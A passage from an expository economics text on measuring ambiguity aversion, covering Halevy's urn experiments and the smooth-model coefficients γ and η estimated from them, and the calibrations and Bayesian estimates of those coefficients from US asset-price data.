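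The link is even stronger for individuals. Of the 142 subjects, 28 were ambiguity neutral, meaning they gave Urns 1 and 2 the same price, and 22 of these reduced the compound lotteries. Of the 114 who were not neutral, only one reduced them. That subject was the only one who behaved as the original smooth model strictly predicts for an ambiguity-averse agent, pricing Urns 1, 3 and 4 equally and Urn 2 lower.

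Halevy sorted the others by how they ranked the three urns with known odds. He classed 58 as using a second utility function for the first stage of any two-stage bet, as in Seo's version of the smooth model. Another 58 fitted a theory by Uzi Segal that has no second utility function, so η measures nothing about their preferences. Segal's agent treats the unknown urn as a compound lottery and distorts the probabilities at each stage, so her ambiguity aversion comes from how she handles known odds. The remaining 25 maximised expected utility.

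This sorting is less certain than the counts make it look. The rankings of 47 subjects fitted none of the theories, and Halevy assigned them to the nearest one. The test for neutrality also requires exactly equal prices, so a subject who misjudged Urn 1 by a few cents would look both ambiguity averse and unable to reduce lotteries. Such errors alone create some association between the two. Seventeen subjects priced every urn at exactly half the prize, perhaps because it is a round number, but the association remains without them. The selling procedure can also mismeasure the values of people who violate expected utility, the group of interest here.

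### A separate attitude or a mistake?

If ambiguity aversion were only a failure to reduce compound lotteries, it would be odd to give it a permanent place in asset prices, because investors could learn to reduce them. Later experiments found a weaker link between the two than Halevy did. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, in a 2011 draft of *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, report that most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound lotteries, whereas most of Halevy's succeeded. Almost a quarter of the subjects who did reduce them were still not neutral to ambiguity. All of these came from the more quantitatively skilled part of the sample, so their response to ambiguity is hard to attribute to bad arithmetic. The published version also reports that aversion to compound risk grows with the overall chance of winning, a pattern that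 a single coefficient fitted at even odds would miss.

*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) tested students and policy makers. Most of them reduced compound lotteries with known odds when the probabilities were simple enough. Their attitude to ambiguity was much more closely related to their treatment of a second layer of *subjective* uncertainty than to their treatment of a second layer of known odds. The smooth model assumes such a difference, because it has a separate function, v, for uncertainty about which model is correct.

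So the two attitudes seem to be separate in some people, more clearly in those who handle probabilities well, but it is less clear that this is true of most people. Halevy's data are the stronger evidence that part of the discount on an unknown urn usually has nothing to do with the odds being unknown, which is the point that matters for measurement.

### From urn prices to coefficients

Halevy did not estimate γ and η, but his averages allow a rough conversion if we treat the prices for bets with a $20 prize as those of one person with exponential utilities. Her price of $8.37 for Urn 1 implies γ = 0.033 per dollar. If she thinks Urn 2 is equally likely to be all red or all black, her price of $6.66 implies η = 0.072 per dollar, about twice γ.

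These numbers also give the model-risk tilt K, which is the reference odds of the good model divided by its risk-neutral odds. With exponential utilities K = exp(ηΔ), and here the model gap Δ is the whole prize of 20. K is about 4.3, so she acts as if the favourable composition had a probability of 0.19 instead of 0.50. For an ambiguity-neutral person with the same γ, K would be 1.9. The small-risk approximation would overstate her premium for model risk by about 8%, which is tolerable for most purposes. An error under 1% would require ηΔ to be no more than 0.5, and here it is 1.4.

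The estimate depends heavily on what she believes about the urn. If she thinks every number of red balls from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the same two prices imply η = 0.135. The models are then closer together on average, so more aversion is needed to explain the same discount. Halevy's subjects never stated their beliefs, and the prices of Urns 1 and 2 cannot be used to tell which η is right.

The stakes cause a more serious problem. The ambiguity premium was 18% of the bet's expected value when the prize was 2 dollars and 17% when it was 20. With fixed coefficients, the percentage should have risen steeply. The 2-dollar prices imply η = 0.24 under the all-or-nothing belief, and someone with that η would sell the 20-dollar bet on Urn 2 for about 2.80 dollars. The actual average was 6.66. A maxmin agent with linear utility would ask for the same percentage at both stakes, as Halevy's subjects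 did on average. (The comparison is between two groups of people, and Halevy also improved the recruitment and instructions for the second round, so it can't carry too much weight.)

Ahn, Choi, Gale and Kariv (2014) found similar evidence in *Estimating Ambiguity Aversion in a Portfolio Choice Experiment*. Subjects divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid in only one state. They knew the probability of one state but not how the rest was divided between the other two. Each person faced many budgets with different prices, which allowed both attitudes to be estimated for each person. Preferences varied a great deal, but subjects often bought equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets even when one was cheaper. Holding equal amounts removes all exposure to the unknown odds. A maxmin agent will do this over a range of prices, while a smooth agent who thinks the two states equally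 likely will always buy at least slightly more of the cheaper asset.

Some other choices can't be explained by any values of γ and η. Jabarian (2022) finds that people tend to choose risky bets over ambiguous ones even when the risky bets are objectively worse. In the smooth model, an agent prefers a bet that is better under every candidate model, however large η is. To the extent that people dislike ambiguity itself, apart from its possible effect on their chances, an η fitted to urn prices will include this dislike and overstate their aversion to bad models.

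### A calibration with three parameters

Economists can't run urn experiments on markets, so they start from a model of consumption and ask which preferences would produce the observed returns. Ju and Miao did this with the three-parameter preferences introduced earlier. In their model, consumption grows by 2.25% a year in a boom and shrinks by 6.79% a year in a recession, with random variation around both rates. These figures come from an existing estimate based on annual US data from 1890 to 1994. The economy is in a boom about 96% of the time. Investors never observe whether it is in a boom or a recession, so they have to infer this from consumption.

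| Parameter | Value | How Ju and Miao chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of intertemporal substitution, 1/ρ | 1.5 | Fixed in advance, following earlier work |
| Risk aversion γ | 2 | Fixed in advance, as a conventional value |
| Discount factor β | 0.975 | Matched, jointly with η, to two averages |
| Ambiguity aversion η | 8.864 | Matched, jointly with β, to two averages |

The two averages are a safe interest rate of 2.66% and an *equity premium*, the extra return on shares, of 5.75%. Two free parameters can usually match two numbers, so matching these averages is not evidence for the model. It has to be tested on facts that Ju and Miao did not target. The volatility of the equity premium is 18.3% in the model, close to the 19.0% in the data, and the expected premium rises in bad times, as it does in reality. The volatility of the safe rate is far too low, at 1.2% against 5.1%, although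 Ju and Miao cite an argument that much of the volatility in the data reflects surprise inflation. The model also fails to reproduce how the predictability of returns strengthens at longer horizons.

The value of η is high partly because γ is low. With ambiguity-neutral investors and γ = 2, the equity premium in this economy is only about 1%, and learning about the regime moves it by a few hundredths of a point at most. The other 4.8 points have to come from η. The calibration therefore shows how much ambiguity aversion would be needed if risk aversion were 2, without establishing that it is 2.

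However, the two parameters can have opposite effects on the equity premium. When ρ = γ, raising risk aversion γ can lower the premium and even make it negative, because bad news makes very risk-averse investors want more shares as a hedge. Raising η increases the premium. An economist who could adjust only γ in that case might never reach 5.75%.

### What the data added

A calibration doesn't measure how uncertain its parameters are. Gallant, Jahan-Parvar and Liu (2019), in *Does Smooth Ambiguity Matter for Asset Pricing?*, estimated the same preferences with Bayesian methods. They started with *prior* distributions for all parameters and updated them with annual US data on share returns, interest rates, consumption and dividends from 1941 to 2015, using the first nine years only to start the calculation. They did this for three descriptions of consumption: Ju and Miao's boom and recession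 regimes, the same regimes with changes in volatility added, and a slow-moving growth rate, known as long-run risk, in place of the regimes. The table gives the mean of each distribution and, in brackets, its central 90%.

| Consumption | γ before | γ after | η before | η after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regimes | 4.9 (3.3–6.8) | 2.8 (0.6–4.6) | 9.1 (6.5–12.5) | 7.0 (5.1–8.9) |
| Two regimes, changing volatility | 4.7 (3.3–6.3) | 1.2 (0.1–4.1) | 9.2 (6.5–12.5) | 10.3 (6.9–13.6) |
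| Long-run risk | 4.8 (2.6–6.6) | 4.7 (1.7–6.4) | 24.9 (17.0–33.0) | 23.4 (10.5–35.5) |

Most of the distance that Gallant and colleagues stress between the two updated coefficients was already in the priors. In the long-run-risk model neither mean moved much, and the range for η became wider, so the data provided little information about η. The estimates of η, 23 in that model and 7 in the first, mostly reflect priors centred on 25 and 9. Gallant and colleagues' claim that their results do not depend crucially on where the priors are centred is easier to accept for γ in the two regime models, where γ fell well below the centre of its prior.

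These ranges also cannot show whether investors are ambiguity neutral, because Gallant and colleagues required η to exceed γ. Comparing each model with a version that sets η equal to γ does test for neutrality, and the results are mixed.

- With two regimes and changing volatility, ambiguity aversion improves the best log likelihood, a measure of fit, from −356.2 to −342.9. This is a large gain for one extra parameter.
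- With long-run risk it rises from −382.1 to −354.0, but the comparison isn't clean. The ambiguity-averse investor has to infer the growth rate, while the neutral one observes it directly.
- With two regimes alone, the neutral version fits *better*, at −385.3 against −392.0.

The last result is strange because the neutral model is the limit of the other as η approaches γ, so a free search over η should find a fit at least as good. The search did not find one, most likely because the prior made values of η near 3 very improbable. In this model, preferences closer to neutrality seem to fit the data better than the reported estimate of 7.

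Even so, the same ambiguity-averse model comes closest to the average returns. It produces an equity premium of 5.8%, compared with 5.3% in the data and 2.9% in the model's neutral version. The likelihood gives a different ranking because it measures fit to the joint behaviour of four series, including consumption and dividends, and average returns are a small part of that. An economist who cares mainly about the equity premium and one who wants the best overall description of the data could reasonably reach different conclusions about η.

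### How far the market's odds are tilted

The ambiguity factor in the stochastic discount factor turns these estimates into a tilt. For a given γ and η, ambiguity aversion multiplies K by

(CE under the good model / CE under the bad model)^(η−γ).

The ratio is at least as large as the difference in one year's growth. In Ju and Miao's economy that difference is 9.0 percentage points, which gives a factor of 1.9. The full gap is larger because recessions tend to last. If each year's consumption revealed the regime, the factor would be about 5.8.

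Ordinary risk aversion contributes a further factor of about 1.5, so K is then close to 9. Long-run odds of 24 to 1 in favour of a boom become risk-neutral odds of less than 3 to 1. The same calculation with Gallant and colleagues' average estimates for the two-regime model gives an ambiguity factor of at least 1.3, and of about 10 if the regime becomes known each year. Their η is lower than Ju and Miao's, but the recessions they estimate last longer, so more is at stake in each one.

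With a 4% chance of the bad regime, the small-risk approximation understates Ju and Miao's premium for model risk by about a quarter if the gap is one year's growth, and by more than half if it is the full gap. The approximation uses only the variance, so it leaves out the extra weight an averse investor gives to a rare, very bad model. In the example with two equally likely models, it overstated the premium.

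### Different doubts, different coefficients

Using a single η means assuming that investors dislike all doubts about the model equally. In *High Order Smooth Ambiguity Preferences and Asset Prices*, Thimme and Völkert (2012) dropped this assumption and gave the investor one coefficient for ordinary shocks to consumption, a second for doubt about its growth rate and a third for doubt about its volatility. They chose the values by hand, keeping the sum at 30, and compared simulated returns with US data from 1930 to 2008.

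| Consumption shocks | Growth | Volatility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Matches most averages, but share prices vary too little relative to dividends |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | Much the same |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | Share returns relatively low, safe rate relatively high |
| 2 | 26 | 2 | Comes closest to the variation in prices relative to dividends |

The first row has an ambiguity-neutral investor and the second has one with standard smooth preferences. Their average returns are so similar that they barely distinguish γ = η = 10 from γ = 2 and η = 14. The best row is awkward for the theory because its investor's third coefficient is below her second, which makes her ambiguity *loving* toward volatility. Nobody estimated these values, so they show which patterns of aversion could work, not which one investors have. The coefficients are also not directly comparable with Ju and Miao's, because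 this model is monthly and theirs is annual.

Option prices can help separate the sources of the equity premium. Liu, Pan and Wang (2005) divide the premium into compensation for ordinary fluctuations, for the risk of crashes and for uncertainty about how crashes behave. Only the total can be inferred from share prices alone, but options differ in how much their value depends on a crash, and the value of a put that pays only after a very large fall depends on little else. Liu, Pan and Wang find that aversion to uncertainty about crashes helps explain why such puts are expensive relative to other options. As with portfolios, the effect would be the same if investors simply expected the worse outcome.

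Gallant and colleagues checked their models against options data that they had not used in the estimation. The *variance risk premium*, the gap between the variance implied by option prices and the variance that investors can expect, averages 11.1 in these data. The two-regime model gives 13.0 with ambiguity aversion and 58.7 without it. The long-run-risk models give values close to zero, and Gallant and colleagues cite Drechsler's work as evidence that such models need sudden jumps to do better. Matching the premium therefore depends on the consumption process as well as on η.

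### Why the laboratory and the market disagree

Ju and Miao used a thought experiment to check whether their ambiguity aversion parameter, η, was plausible. A person with risk aversion γ = 2 and η = 8.864 can bet on an urn with known even odds or on one that is either all black or all white. If the prize is 1% of her wealth, her ambiguity premium is 1.7% of the bet's expected value. Laboratory subjects typically ask for a premium of 10–20%, so Ju and Miao call their η small and reasonable.

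The conclusion depends on the assumption that the prize is 1% of her wealth. If it is 10%, the premium is about 16%, in line with the laboratory result. If it is 0.1%, which is 20 dollars for someone with 20,000, the premium is 0.17%, a hundredth of what Halevy found. To match his subjects, that person would need a relative η of more than 1,400 to explain the premium and a relative γ of about 660 to explain her price for the urn with known odds. Nobody invests as if they were that averse to risk or ambiguity, so people evidently judge small bets in isolation from their wealth, and a coefficient estimated from an urn can't simply be applied to a portfolio.

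Experiments and markets also reflect the attitudes of different people. A representative investor stands for shareholders, weighted by their holdings, whereas an experiment averages over whoever takes part. Makarov (2023) cites evidence that ambiguity-averse people are more likely to stay out of the stock market, in which case prices would be set by people who are less averse to ambiguity or even seek it. He also questions the practice of ruling out ambiguity-seeking investors because calibrated models have ambiguity-averse ones. Requiring η to exceed γ, as in the estimates above, excludes ambiguity-seeking investors.

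Finally, estimates from markets depend on what the economist assumes investors believe about the economy, whereas an experimenter can control what subjects know about an urn. In the two-regime estimates of Gallant and colleagues, the chance that a boom gives way to a contraction is about 0.4% a year, or once in 250 years. Seventy-five years of data is barely enough to test a belief about such a rare event. If investors thought contractions were more frequent, a smaller η would explain the same share prices.
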